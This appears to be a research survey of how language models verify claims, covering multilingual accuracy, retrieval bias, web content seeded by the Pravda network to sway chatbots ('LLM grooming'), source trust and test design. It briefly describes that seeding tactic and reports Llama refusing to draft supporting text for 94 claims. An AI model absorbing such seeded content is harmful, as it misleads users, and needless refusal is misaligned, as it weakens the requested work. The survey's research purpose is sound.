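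Shah took 190 claims in each of English, German, Greek and Romanian from EuroVerdict, a collection of European fact-checks. The gold evidence for each claim is the fact-checking article, from which GPT-4o-mini removed every sentence that gave away the verdict. Shah then damaged the articles in four ways:

- Random drop deletes sentences at random.
- Targeted drop deletes the sentences most similar to the claim.
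- Misleading edit keeps those similar sentences but changes details in them.
- Replacement mix swaps sentences for unrelated ones in the same language.

Each method affected either 40% or 70% of the sentences it targeted, so every claim had eight damaged versions of its evidence as well as the original. Two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, classified the claims as "supported", "refuted", "not enough evidence" or "conflicting evidence". Shah also had GPT-4o-mini translate the Greek and Romanian claims into English. The table gives accuracy with undamaged evidence.

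| Claims | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 80.0% | 58.4% |
| German | 70.5% | 63.7% |
| Greek | 24.7% | 46.8% |
| Greek, translated into English | 64.2% | 51.1% |
| Romanian | 17.9% | 34.2% |
| Romanian, translated into English | 50.5% | 42.6% |

Misleading edits lowered accuracy the most. In English, Llama's accuracy fell from 80.0% to 22.1% with the weaker edits and 16.8% with the stronger ones. In German, it fell from 70.5% to 30.5% and 24.2%, respectively. Deleting the most relevant sentences lowered accuracy less, and Llama scored 55.8% in English at the weaker setting. Unrelated sentences had little effect in German at the weaker setting, with Llama scoring 66.8%.

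Shah concludes that losses are larger in languages with fewer resources, but Llama's results don't fit that pattern. Under the stronger misleading edits, its score fell 63 points in English and 46 in German, while in Romanian it could fall by at most 18. Greek and Romanian scores were already low before the edits, which is a different problem from being more sensitive to them.

Shah's accuracy measure is also seriously flawed, because it counts a verdict as correct only if it is "refuted", and none of the claims is labelled "supported". A model that always answered "refuted" would therefore get a perfect score. Llama's German score corresponds to 134 of 190 claims, but only 109 of the German claims are labelled "refuted", so the measure apparently counts some "refuted" verdicts as correct even when the claim has a different label.

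This changes how to interpret the drop from 80.0% to 16.8%. If an edit removes the contradiction between an article and a claim, a verifier that follows its instructions should stop answering "refuted". The drop shows that altered evidence can easily mislead Llama, which matters to anyone who relies on the verdict, but it doesn't show that the model reasoned badly. Two larger models, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4.1, also graded the answers on reasoning, use of evidence and several kinds of bias. DeepSeek's average score for Llama in English fell only from 19 to 15.5 out of 25. Shah suspects that such grading underestimates the damage, but sensible reasoning from false evidence would also explain the smaller drop.

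### Translation as a remedy

Shah's translated claims provide a cleaner test of language, because the content of the claims stays the same. Translation into English raised Llama's score by 39 points for Greek and 33 for Romanian. Qwen, which had scored higher in both languages before translation, gained only 4 and 8 points. Much of Llama's difficulty therefore came from the language of the claims. But because the score counts "refuted" verdicts, the gain could partly reflect a greater tendency to reject claims in English.

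On translated Greek claims, Llama still scored well below the 80% it reached on English ones. Shah attributes part of the remaining gap to lost context and oversimplification. The two sets also contain different claims, so there is no reason to expect identical scores.

Translation works with any model, while the correction by Ahmad and colleagues needs access to a model's internal activity. But translation can't supply missing knowledge. If a model has never learned about a Romanian town, translating a claim about it into English won't help, and an English search query may miss the one Romanian article that settles the claim. Searching in the original language and judging in English might avoid missing such articles, but Shah supplied the evidence and so did not test searching.

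### Matching posts to existing fact-checks

The scarcity of fact-checks in small languages would matter less if verifiers could use those from other languages. *Lost in translation* (2023) analysed more than 250,000 fact-checks in 95 languages and found that a third of the claims checked more than once appeared in more than one language. The wording of claims changed over time, and it changed more between languages than within one. *Autonomation, Not Automation* (2022) surveyed 22 European organisations and found that those in Central and Eastern Europe considered searching existing fact-checks a more urgent problem than those in Western Europe did.

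*Investigating Language and Retrieval Bias in Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection* (Vykopal, Karamolegkou and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of whether six open models could judge if a fact-check was relevant to a social media post. The test used 16,000 pairs in 20 languages, half of them same-language and half cross-language, and 16% of the pairs were true matches. With English instructions, macro-F1 averaged over all models and prompts was 0.67 for same-language pairs and 0.61 for cross-language pairs. The best model, Qwen3 14B with step-by-step reasoning, scored 0.85 and 0.78. The two halves contain different pairs, so language may not explain the whole difference.

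The researchers then translated the instructions but not the posts or fact-checks. When a post and fact-check were in the same language, Qwen3 14B scored 0.09 lower with a bare question in that language than with one in English. When the prompt also described the task, it scored 0.03 higher with instructions in the local language. Gemma 3 27B scored higher with local-language instructions under every type of prompt, by up to 0.11. Always using English instructions, or always using local ones, could therefore reduce accuracy with some models.

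Before a model can judge whether a fact-check matches a post, a retriever has to find the fact-check. Vykopal and colleagues tested a multilingual retriever on 1,239 posts. It ranked a correct fact-check first for 39% of the posts and in the top twenty for 89%. The text it ranked first most often, for 12 posts, was a fragment of computer code that had entered the collection by mistake. It ranked a link to a Google Drive file first for five. The researchers call this retrieval bias, a tendency to return some entries too often regardless of relevance. Frequency alone doesn't prove bias, since a popular fact-check may be the right answer for several posts, but a fragment of code is never the right answer. Filtering the results with Qwen3 8B raised the share of posts with a correct fact-check in first place to 63%, while filtering with Llama 3.1 8B left it at 39%.

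### Rare facts without retrieval

Language models have trouble recalling some facts in any language because few documents mention them. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval* (Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 ways of using a model's own knowledge to judge claims, on nine datasets. One dataset, based on PopQA, records how often people view each subject's Wikipedia page, so the researchers could compare obscure subjects with famous ones.

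The researchers' own method, INTRA, uses the model's internal activity while it processes a claim. At each of the middle layers, a small classifier estimates the probability that the claim is true, and a formula combines the estimates. They trained INTRA on PopQA claims and tested it on different subjects and types of question. The table shows AUROC for INTRA, a model that simply states a verdict, and the same model with five Google results.

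| Method | PopQA | Web topics missing from Wikipedia | Fact-checked claims in 25 languages | Average of nine datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, stated verdict | 0.728 | 0.738 | 0.519 | 0.747 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with search | 0.728 | 0.710 | 0.733 | 0.777 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, INTRA | 0.893 | 0.735 | 0.571 | 0.777 |
| GPT-4.1, stated verdict | 0.847 | 0.818 | 0.628 | 0.840 |

INTRA matches search on average only because the average includes PopQA, which supplied INTRA's training data. On the other eight datasets, INTRA averages 0.762, compared with 0.783 for search. INTRA takes about 0.06 seconds per claim, while search takes almost a second.

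INTRA did best at every level of subject popularity. A simpler method, which scores a claim by how probable its wording is under the model, did better on more popular subjects and failed on the rarest. This makes sense because a model trained on almost no text about a person has little basis for assigning a higher probability to a true sentence about them than to a false one.

On PopQA, search raised Ministral 8B's score from 0.64 to 0.76 and Phi-4-mini's from 0.63 to 0.78, but it did not help Llama. The false claims in this dataset are wrong answers that Llama had given, which may make Llama unusually likely to accept them.

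Search helped most on the multilingual claims. Llama 8B scored 0.733 with search, while the much larger GPT-4.1 scored 0.628 without it. Some of this advantage may come from finding the original fact-checks online, as the researchers do not describe removing them from the search results. Llama's low score without search also reflects more than missing knowledge, because models asked for a verdict on claims not in English refused or gave a similar non-answer in up to 58% of cases.

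Only five languages had enough claims for separate results. The best method for each language scored 0.71 in Romanian, 0.69 in Tamil, 0.67 in Indonesian, 0.64 in Georgian and 0.59 in Portuguese. Portuguese almost certainly has the most training text of the five, so its claims are probably harder. The best method also varied by language, but with so few claims, picking it after seeing the results tends to exaggerate its lead.

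### Have the gaps narrowed?

The regional gap did not narrow between the first two rounds of tests. When models had no evidence to consult, it averaged 14 points for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and about 16 points for the three newer models that Coelho and colleagues tested in late 2024 and early 2025. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 were still more accurate in both groups of regions than the average of the older models.

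There is more reason for optimism about the language gap. In the study by Ahmad and colleagues, it was widest in the smallest models, and their correction eliminated it in Qwen 32B and Llama 70B. But both models are far smaller than the leading commercial models of late 2026, and the study's eight languages all have large amounts of text. Neither study measures how today's strongest models handle claims in Khmer or Assamese.

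General scores for factual accuracy can't fill this gap, because the benchmarks have the same blind spots. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) examined SimpleQA, a widely used set of short factual questions, and found that 362 questions, or 8.4%, concern the Global South. Of these, 128 are about Colombia, including 117 about when a municipality was founded. The rest of the Global South accounts for 234 questions, about 5% of the test, so a model could get them all wrong and still score almost 95%.

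## Which sources a verifier finds and believes

A verifier may understand the language of a claim and still misjudge the claim because of its sources. For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index (GDI) asked two models with web search whether Russia had taken control of Volnoye, a village in Ukraine. According to GDI, this never happened, so mainstream media had nothing to report and the claim appeared only on sites aligned with the Russian state. In one answer, Mistral Large confirmed the claim and named the Russian Ministry of Defence as its source. Claude Sonnet 5 also reported the ministry's announcement, but added that it had found no independent confirmation.

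Bias can enter at three steps here. The web contained only one side's account, the search returned that account, and the model had to decide how much to trust a ministry's statement.

### Seeded content and gaps in coverage

The best-known dispute about what the web contains concerns the Pravda network, a group of websites that publish pro-Russian material in many languages. The network has more than 190 sites and published 3.6 million articles in 2024 alone, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on the development of a multilingual model. The sites collect material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers and produce nothing original, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The Decoder reports that one of them has fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. Several researchers have concluded that the network is really aimed at language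 models. They call the tactic LLM grooming, which means flooding the web with false stories so that they enter training data or search results.

In early 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the network and found that a third of their answers repeated the stories. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) dispute this result in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*. They object that NewsGuard did not publish its full prompts, chose obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and counted answers that flagged a story as disinformation together with answers that repeated it.

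Researchers put 13 prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site.

| Prompts | Answers | Answers citing a Pravda site |
|---|---|---|
| 3 on widely debunked claims | 96 | 0 |
| 5 from NewsGuard's test | 160 | 14 |
| 5 on details found only in Pravda stories | 160 | 20 |

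Alyukov and colleagues attribute the citations to data voids, topics that reliable sources barely cover. They argue that if grooming worked, Pravda sites would appear in answers to all kinds of prompts. But a campaign aimed at neglected topics would also produce the pattern in the table, and the researchers concede that someone may create a void on purpose. Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, describes earlier research in which hostile states appear to target data voids, and Lawfare reports both deliberate seeding and unintended spread. The two explanations are compatible, because grooming concerns why the sites exist and data voids concern why a search finds them.

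The network also explains fewer of the chatbots' errors than the dispute suggests. Only four of the 21 false answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim, so the other 17 must have had a different basis. Gemini gave 14 of the false answers, while nearly all the Pravda citations came from Copilot. The links show only what a search returned, so they can't establish whether the network's articles have influenced a model's training.

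GDI asked only about data voids and got much higher figures. Each model gave 128 answers on false or contested claims, and about 70% of the answers repeated the claim, though many of these attributed it to its source or expressed doubt. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it (about 20% of all its answers), and Mistral did so in 48% (about 34% of all its answers). Mistral was also inconsistent. Its eight answers to the Volnoye question ranged from accepting the claim to finding no evidence for it.

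Another 2026 test, by the think tank Demos, covered 3,000 answers from five models. About one in six answers supported claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian organisation under EU sanctions, while 52% rebutted them, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026). Demos also describes the tactic of placing false material on sites that look credible, which a list of suspect sites would miss. The EU has blocked the state outlets RT and Sputnik since 2022, but most chatbots still give users access to content from sanctioned Russian media, according to a Reporters Without Borders investigation described in The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026).

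The rates in these studies range from 5% to about a third, mainly because the questions differ. None of the studies measured how often people ask about such topics, so they can't show how often an ordinary user sees a false answer of this kind.

### Reference works written by a model

Language models now also write some of the sources that verifiers read. Grok, a model from xAI, writes every article in Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia launched in October 2025. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) compared the two encyclopedias' articles on 1,394 members of government. Four models (Claude, DeepSeek, Grok and Mistral) rated each article on a five-point scale from strongly biased against the politician to strongly biased in favour.

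The four models rated 39% of Grokipedia's articles and 30% of Wikipedia's as biased. Grokipedia tended to favour politicians on the economic right, while Wikipedia tended to favour socially liberal ones. All four models rated Grokipedia less neutral on average, although the difference was smallest in Grok's ratings. The percentages depend heavily on the model, since Claude rated 25% of the articles neutral and DeepSeek 87%. The instructions defined neutrality much as Wikipedia does, which might have favoured Wikipedia, but 86% of the ratings stayed the same in a smaller test without the definition. The ratings do not measure accuracy, and a biased article can still be factually correct.

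The greater danger for a verifier may be that Grokipedia looks like an independent source but often isn't. Vlahos and colleagues cite research that calls it a "synthetic derivative" of Wikipedia, and studies that found its citations poorer than Wikipedia's, especially on controversial subjects. Chatbots have already begun to cite it. A verifier that finds the same statement in both encyclopedias could count it as confirmed by two sources when one copied the other.

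Models may also favour machine-written text. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) cites a 2024 study in which models given conflicting passages preferred information generated by a language model. If newer models do the same, machine-written pages could gain influence from this preference as well as from their number.

### Slanted searches and stable verdicts

A search can miss evidence that is worded differently from the claim, and it can also return results that favour one side. Bakke and Heggelund (2025), in *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, tested for the second problem in HerO, an open fact-checking system that uses HyDE to search with model-written drafts of a fact-check. For 500 AVeriTeC claims, they had Llama 3.1 8B write drafts that supported the claim, refuted it or gave a balanced view, then ran the rest of the system separately on each set.

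The slant of the drafts clearly affected the search. To compare two lists of results, Bakke and Heggelund used Jaccard similarity, J, which is the number of documents the lists share divided by the number of different documents in the two combined. It was 0.42 between supporting and refuting drafts, and 0.56 between refuting and balanced ones. They describe about half of the evidence as unique to each version, but that is roughly its share of the combined pool. For two lists of equal length,

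share of each list that is unique = (1 − J) / (1 + J)

This gives about 41% for the first pair and 28% for the second.

The overall share of each verdict hardly changed. Compared with HerO's ordinary drafts, supporting drafts raised the share of "supported" verdicts from 28.4% to 32.4% and lowered the share of "refuted" verdicts from 66.8% to 62.8%. With the other drafts, no verdict's share changed by more than 0.8 points.

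Bakke and Heggelund suggest that the verdict depends on a few key passages, or that different documents convey much the same information. Both suggestions fit their example of a false claim that the Republican politician Matt Gaetz was part of a company that paid $75 million over hospice fraud. Every version of the search found the same two passages about a lawsuit against a company his father had helped to found, and the results differed mostly further down the list.

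Individual verdicts could still have changed in ways that cancel out in the totals, though. In the same example, the four versions produced three different verdicts. The ordinary and balanced drafts led to the same first four passages, yet one verdict was "not enough information" and the other "refuted". The system also strongly tended to answer "refuted", which would keep the totals steady regardless of the evidence. Having some evidence mattered much more than its slant. Without any evidence, Llama answered "not enough information" for 47% of the claims, compared with 2.4% for the ordinary system.

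Llama refused to write at least one supporting draft for 94 of the 500 claims, including the claim that 5G causes COVID-19. It refused to write a refuting draft for only two. The damage was limited because each claim had eight drafts, and the affected claims lost two or three on average. But a refusal gives the search nothing useful to match, so the system searches less thoroughly for evidence supporting shocking claims, including those that are true.

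### The sources that search models cite

DeVerna and colleagues looked at the sources that commercial models choose. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek on 6,137 PolitiFact claims, using PolitiFact's six ratings as labels. Answering from memory, the standard models scored a macro-F1 of only about 0.1 to 0.3. Web search raised macro-F1 by 0.50 for GPT-4o and 0.35 for GPT-4o mini. The Gemini models did worse with search and almost never cited a page.

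Much of the gain for the GPT models probably came from finding the verdict in PolitiFact's own article on the claim. GPT-4o linked to at least one page in 64% of its answers and to that article in 46%. The figures for GPT-4o mini were 63% and 44%.

DeVerna and colleagues measured political leaning with a score based on who had shared each website on Twitter between 2011 and 2022. The score runs from −1 for a site that only Democrats shared to 1 for a site that only Republicans shared. The most common score among the citations was about −0.3, which is PolitiFact's score, and the citations still leaned left after the researchers removed PolitiFact. Nearly 99% of the sources counted as generally credible under NewsGuard's ratings, according to Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*.

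The score measures a site's audience, not the slant or accuracy of its reporting. A page of official vaccine statistics would count as left-leaning if mostly Democrats shared it. It is also unclear whether the leaning comes from the model, the search engine or the supply of relevant pages. To find out, researchers would have to compare the cited pages with all the pages the search could have returned for the same claim.

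Older models showed a similar preference without any search. In *An Empirical Analysis of LLMs for Countering Misinformation*, Proma, Pate and colleagues (2025) gave three models a list of ten news outlets and asked them to support or rebut 12 political statements with headlines from those outlets. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku mostly named left-leaning outlets such as the *Washington Post* and CNN. The models invented nearly all the headlines, and 3,990 of GPT-4o mini's 4,096 complete citations had no close match among real articles. A preference for certain outlets can therefore come from training alone, although the list contained four left-leaning outlets and three right-leaning ones.

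### Claims built from Community Notes

A different test compares the sources that models find with those that people chose for the same claims. On the social network X, volunteers can write Community Notes, which add context to posts they consider misleading. X displays a note once contributors with different viewpoints have rated it helpful. *CommunityFact* (Singh, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026) turned helpful notes from 2025 into 15,992 claims about politics and finance in English, Spanish, French, Japanese and Portuguese.

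GPT-5.5 read each post with its note and wrote claims that make sense on their own. A claim counts as false if the post asserted it and the note refuted it, and as true if the note stated or confirmed it. For example, one post yielded the false claim that JPMorgan Chase had disclosed $4.875 billion in silver losses in a filing of 27 December 2025. The true claim, that the bank's filing of 8 December did not mention silver, came from the note.

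Singh and colleagues tested ten models on the most recent 3,578 claims, 63% of them true. The table gives macro-F1 for the three models with web search. The last column gives their scores when they also received the links from the note.

| Model | Claim only | With reasoning | With search | With search and the note's links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 0.381 | 0.548 | 0.756 | 0.771 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.680 | 0.670 | 0.781 | 0.775 |
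| Grok-4.3 | 0.539 | 0.716 | 0.838 | 0.858 |

Search helped every model, but Grok's rise from 0.539 to 0.838 may not be due to search alone. Reasoning without search raised its score to 0.716. If Grok also reasoned while searching, which is unclear from the paper, search accounts for only about 0.12 of the 0.30 gain. GPT-5-nano's first score is no better than the 0.386 it would get by answering "true" every time.

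Singh and colleagues conclude that every model without search scores below the weakest model with it. This is true of the overall scores but not of every group of claims. On 106 French claims about finance, Grok without search scored 0.767, higher than GPT-5-nano with search, which scored 0.595.

The models' sources differed widely from those in the volunteers' notes. The notes cited 1.9 pages on average and often linked to government sites, established news outlets, Wikipedia and X itself. The next table shows how many pages each model cited per claim and how much the websites overlapped with those in the notes, on a scale from 0 to 1.

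| Model | Pages, search only | Overlap, search only | Pages, with the note's links | Overlap, with the note's links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 1.0 | 0.13 | 1.4 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.8 | 0.04 | 2.5 | 0.02 |
| Grok-4.3 | 21.9 | 0.62 | 13.9 | 0.94 |

The two models whose sources moved closer to the notes also became more accurate, and Singh and colleagues attribute this to choosing better sources. That is plausible, but the gains were only 1.5 and 2.0 points, and three models are too few to establish a pattern. A model that cites 22 pages also has far more chances to match a note than one that cites a single page. Gemini's overlap is hard to interpret because many of its citations were links to Google result pages, which do not show what the model read.

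The search may also have returned the notes themselves. The models were given each claim and its date and told to use evidence from the web, but the instructions did not exclude X, the notes or pages published later. X shows helpful notes under the posts they correct, and Grok drew heavily on social platforms. Finding the note would settle most claims, especially the true ones that GPT-5.5 had written from the note's own text. Singh and colleagues do not report how often this happened, but they plan to release the search logs, which could show it. Until then, the scores with search measure how well models check claims that volunteers have already checked, and may overstate how well they would do on new ones.

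The labels also limit how high an accurate verifier can score. When the researchers checked 361 claims independently, they agreed with 90.3% of the labels, so a verifier that was right about every claim would match only about nine in ten. Some of the disagreements concerned contested framings, such as the status of Kashmir.

### When sources disagree

A verifier that has found several sources may have to choose between them. Schuster, Gautam and Markert tested how 13 open models do this, ranging from 3 to 72 billion parameters. They took fictional people, buildings, companies and events from an existing dataset, NeoQA, so the models had no memory to rely on. Each prompt contained two tables that differed in a single detail, such as a person's nationality, and asked which answer was right. The researchers then attributed the tables to invented sources, for example a town's civil registry and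 a social media user called @GrantedMortal7505. They measured

source preference = P(answer, with sources named) − P(answer, without sources)

If a model gives an answer a probability of 50% without sources and 65% when it comes from the registry, the preference for the registry is 15 percentage points. Each pair of tables appeared in both orders because models often favour a table for its position.

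Overall, the models ranked government sources first, then newspapers, with individuals and social media users last. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. Models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and users with more followers. A named person's age, gender or academic title had only weak effects, as did a poster's job in the experiments on speaker cues.

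Repetition could reverse this order. Schuster, Gautam and Markert paired one table from a government source with contradictory information from social media, and presented the same social media information in three ways.

| Contrary information | Shift towards it, in points |
|---|---|
| Two tables from two different users | 33.9 |
| Two tables from the same user | 30.0 |
| One table that names both users | 6.2 |

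The models responded mainly to repeated text, although the number of people supporting a claim can be a better reason to give it weight. They switched from the government's answer to a user's when that user's table appeared twice, but kept the government's answer when a single table came from two users.

A verifier that counts copied reports as independent evidence can become far too confident in a claim. Suppose a certain kind of report is three times as likely to appear if a claim is true as if it is false. One report multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 3, and six independent reports multiply them by 3⁶, or 729. If one site published the report and five others copied it, the odds should rise only by a factor of 3. A network that republishes the same stories on many sites exploits this error.

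Telling the models to weigh credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original order. Fine-tuning worked better. The researchers trained Gemma 3 4B to answer prompts containing a repeated table as the original model answered them without the repetition. Combined with a prompt about credibility, this cut the effect of repetition from 33.2 to 7.2 points when comparing government and social media sources, although neither type had appeared in training.

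The experiment leaves out much of what real fact-checking involves. The two answers were equally plausible, the evidence was two tidy tables, and the models could not reason before answering. Larger current models may handle copies better. Still, asking a model which sources it trusts is a poor substitute for such a test, because in 38 of 195 comparisons the models' stated preference was significantly opposed to the one they showed when they had to choose an answer.

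### When an institution deserves trust

A preference for institutions is sound when the institution is in a position to know the fact and has little reason to misstate it. For example, a civil registry is a better source for a birth date than an anonymous account. The preference is risky when the institution is a party to the dispute. In the Volnoye case, a verifier that always ranked government sources first would give the Russian Ministry of Defence's announcement more weight than a resident's post from the village.

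Even a careful institution can be wrong or change its position, as happened with the claim about the origin of COVID-19. Schuster, Gautam and Markert generally favour trusting institutions but reject any ranking of sources that ignores context. They point out that lobbyists can capture institutions, and that people from marginalised groups may be more credible about their own treatment than the official account. They also cite a 1951 study in which Americans trusted an individual expert, the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, more than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* about atomic submarines.

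A verifier can avoid some of these errors by separating the claim that the ministry announced the capture of Volnoye from the claim that its troops hold the village. The first claim is true, and the ministry is the best possible source for it, but the second needs evidence from someone else. Ten newspapers that quote the ministry confirm only the first. CommunityFact's labels follow the same distinction, so a claim that someone made a statement can be true even if the statement is false.

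### Curated collections as a remedy

If the open web is the problem, one solution is to let a verifier read only selected sources. DeVerna and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write 24,451 summaries of PolitiFact articles, then gave each model the three, six or nine closest to the claim. Macro-F1 rose to 0.90 for GPT-4o and 0.89 for DeepSeek-V3. Even GPT-4o with web search gained 0.16. Among the standard models, the smallest Llama improved least, by 0.26.

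Every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, so these scores do not show that the models can work out a verdict from good evidence. The summary of the article about the claim being checked was among the top three results 96% of the time and the top six 98% of the time. A model only had to recognise that summary and copy its verdict. A model that always did this would have rated about 98% of the claims correctly, so even GPT-4o made some mistakes.

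DeVerna and colleagues conclude that language models are limited mainly by access to the right information rather than by their reasoning about it. Their experiment cannot separate the two, because the information given to the models included the answer. Summaries without verdicts would test reasoning more fairly, and removing the matching article would show how much the collection helps with a new claim. The result is still useful for claims that circulate again after a fact-checker has checked them, though any errors in PolitiFact's ratings would carry over to the verifier's answers.

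Blocking bad sources requires less work than collecting good ones. GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 matched answers without the list, and for one with it. But the number of answers that agreed with the claim did not clearly change, possibly because other sites carry the same stories. The counts were 10 and 13, too few to show a difference.

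TildeOpen's developers apply the same idea to training data. They exclude domains under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network, and filter Russian-language text by topic because most of it is produced under Russian law. This can keep propaganda out of what a model learns, but it doesn't affect what a later web search returns.

Removing unreliable sites also does not create a reliable report about Volnoye. If the search then finds nothing relevant, the right verdict is "not enough information". Schuster, Gautam and Markert gave their 13 models the option of saying that a question had no answer. Nine of the models assigned that option an average probability below 13%, although nothing in the tables could settle which answer was right.

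## Tests that separate the causes of failure

Suppose a verifier gets 81% of political claims right but only 58% of medical ones. Its developer can find out whether the search or the reading is at fault by testing the verifier on the same claims without evidence, with the evidence it retrieves, and with gold evidence.

### A test plan with invented numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented. The developer collects 500 political and 500 medical claims, half of them true. Each claim comes with gold evidence that settles it, so an answer of "not enough information" counts as an error. The model, prompt and scoring stay the same throughout.

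| Evidence | Political | Medical | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 45% | −17 |
| Retrieved | 81% | 58% | −23 |
| Gold | 90% | 82% | −8 |

Errors that remain with gold evidence are put down to reading, and errors that gold evidence removes are put down to retrieval:

reading loss = 100% − accuracy with gold evidence

retrieval loss = accuracy with gold evidence − accuracy with retrieved evidence

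Reading loss rises by 8 points, from 10 to 18, and retrieval loss rises by 15, from 9 to 24. Together, these increases account for the full 23-point drop, and retrieval deserves attention first because it contributes more.

Memory changes how much a failed search reduces accuracy, rather than adding a third part to this sum. A verifier that lacks the right document may still answer correctly from memory. To measure this effect, the developer records whether the search found the gold evidence for each claim.

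| | Political | Medical |
|---|---|---|
| Gold evidence found | 315 of 350 right (90%) | 164 of 200 right (82%) |
| Gold evidence missed | 90 of 150 right (60%) | 126 of 300 right (42%) |

When the verifier does as well with found evidence as with gold evidence alone, as it does here,

retrieval loss = share missed × (accuracy with gold evidence − accuracy when missed)

This gives a loss of 0.30 × 30 = 9 points for politics and 0.60 × 40 = 24 points for medicine. The medical search fails twice as often, and each failure loses more points because the verifier has a weaker fallback. If only the failure rate had changed, the loss would have been 0.60 × 30 = 18 points, which leaves 6 points for the weaker fallback. If only the loss per failure had changed, the total would have been 0.30 × 40 = 12 points, which attributes 3 points to the fallback. The weaker fallback therefore accounts for 3 to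 6 points of the 15-point difference, depending on which change is calculated first.

The fallback includes give-away wording as well as memory. A word-count classifier trained on other claims from the same domain has no world knowledge, so any score above chance must come from wording. Entity masking and claims about events after the training cutoff test memory more directly, with the complications described earlier. With 500 claims, each accuracy figure has a 95% margin of error of about 3 to 4 points. The 23-point drop is far larger than that margin, but the share due to weaker fallback is not.

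### When the subtraction misleads

The subtraction assumes that gold evidence is enough to decide the claim but doesn't state the verdict. Fact-checking articles usually do state it, so reading loss will look too small unless the developer removes those sentences, as Shah did.

The formula also assumes that retrieval fails only by leaving evidence out. If irrelevant passages mislead the verifier, the formula attributes the resulting errors to retrieval, even though a better verifier would have ignored those passages. A fourth condition that mixes gold evidence with the retrieved passages would reveal this. If accuracy stays close to the gold score, the verifier was missing evidence. If accuracy drops well below it, the other passages are misleading the verifier.

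A third problem appears when the test includes claims that the evidence cannot settle. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) checked 293 claims with a nine-billion-parameter Qwen model, using either small collections built from the annotated evidence or the full source collections. On 100 FEVER claims, accuracy fell from 81% with the small collection to 62% with the full one, which looks like a retrieval loss of 19 points.

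| FEVER claims | Small collection | Full Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Supported or refuted | 57 of 66 right | 56 of 66 right |
| Not enough information | 24 of 34 right | 6 of 34 right |

Nearly all of the loss was on claims labelled "not enough information". The small collections often held nothing about the subjects of these claims, which made that answer easy. Full Wikipedia has pages on those subjects, and when the model used it, it usually answered "supported" or "refuted". Pavlíček and colleagues did not check whether the pages justified those verdicts. Finding more gold evidence would not have helped, since these claims have none.

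Pavlíček and colleagues recommend tracing the gold evidence through each step. The developer records whether it is in the collection, among the search results and in the text the model reads, and then compares the model's verdict with the system's final verdict. The two verdicts can differ because many systems check the model's answer against rules. In their test with small collections, the system labelled 34 supported or refuted claims "not enough information", although the model had all the gold evidence for 33 of them. In 15 of those 33 cases, the model itself had not labelled the claim supported or refuted, and in the other 18, rules had overturned its verdict.

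One rule required an extra check whenever a claim reported what someone had said. The claim "35% of revenue goes to states" triggered it because the software mistook "states" for a verb. On AVeriTeC, the rules together lowered accuracy from 71% to 65%. The three-condition test would have classified these errors as poor reading.

Even a real retrieval loss may be hard to fix by searching more. Pavlíček and colleagues also tested an agent that chose its own searches, on 714 new Wikipedia claims. It used almost nine model calls per claim but scored 1.5 points lower than a single search (95% interval for the difference: −5.2 to +2.1). In *Peerify* (2026), a benchmark of claims made in peer reviews, giving verifiers the whole paper did not raise accuracy on some sets of claims. In a sample of 150 errors from another set of claims, 55% occurred because the verifier had the right passage but required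 it to restate some minor detail, and 36% because the search missed the passage.

Repeated runs are also necessary. When Pavlíček and colleagues sent identical requests for all 293 claims a second time, 20 verdicts changed, although randomness was switched off. Accuracy changed by only one claim per dataset, but by up to five points when they repeated a test on the full collections. Accuracy differences this small, like those within the range of label noise, are weak evidence about a cause.

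### What a random split hides

Researchers usually split a dataset into training and test claims at random. Claims about the same event, from the same publisher or based on the same document then end up in both sets, and the verifier can score well by relying on that overlap. To test for a particular shift, researchers have to keep whole groups of claims out of training, such as all those from one publisher.

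| Held out of training | What the test measures | Example for medical claims |
|---|---|---|
| An event | Whether the verifier copes with new names and facts | Every claim about one vaccine trial |
| A publisher | Whether it has learned a house style or reputation | Everything from one health site |
| A period | Whether it copes with later claims | Claims from after a fixed date |
| A domain | Whether skills learned elsewhere transfer | All medical claims |

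Publisher splits matter because a model may learn to recognise the few outlets that supply a dataset's reliable news. Verhoeven and colleagues explain that fact-checkers mostly publish on false stories, so dataset builders often take true ones from a handful of mainstream publishers.

Near-duplicates also make a test smaller than it looks. Pavlíček and colleagues used 100 FEVER claims that belong to only 43 families of related claims, so they resampled whole families when they calculated uncertainty. A split should likewise keep each family on one side.

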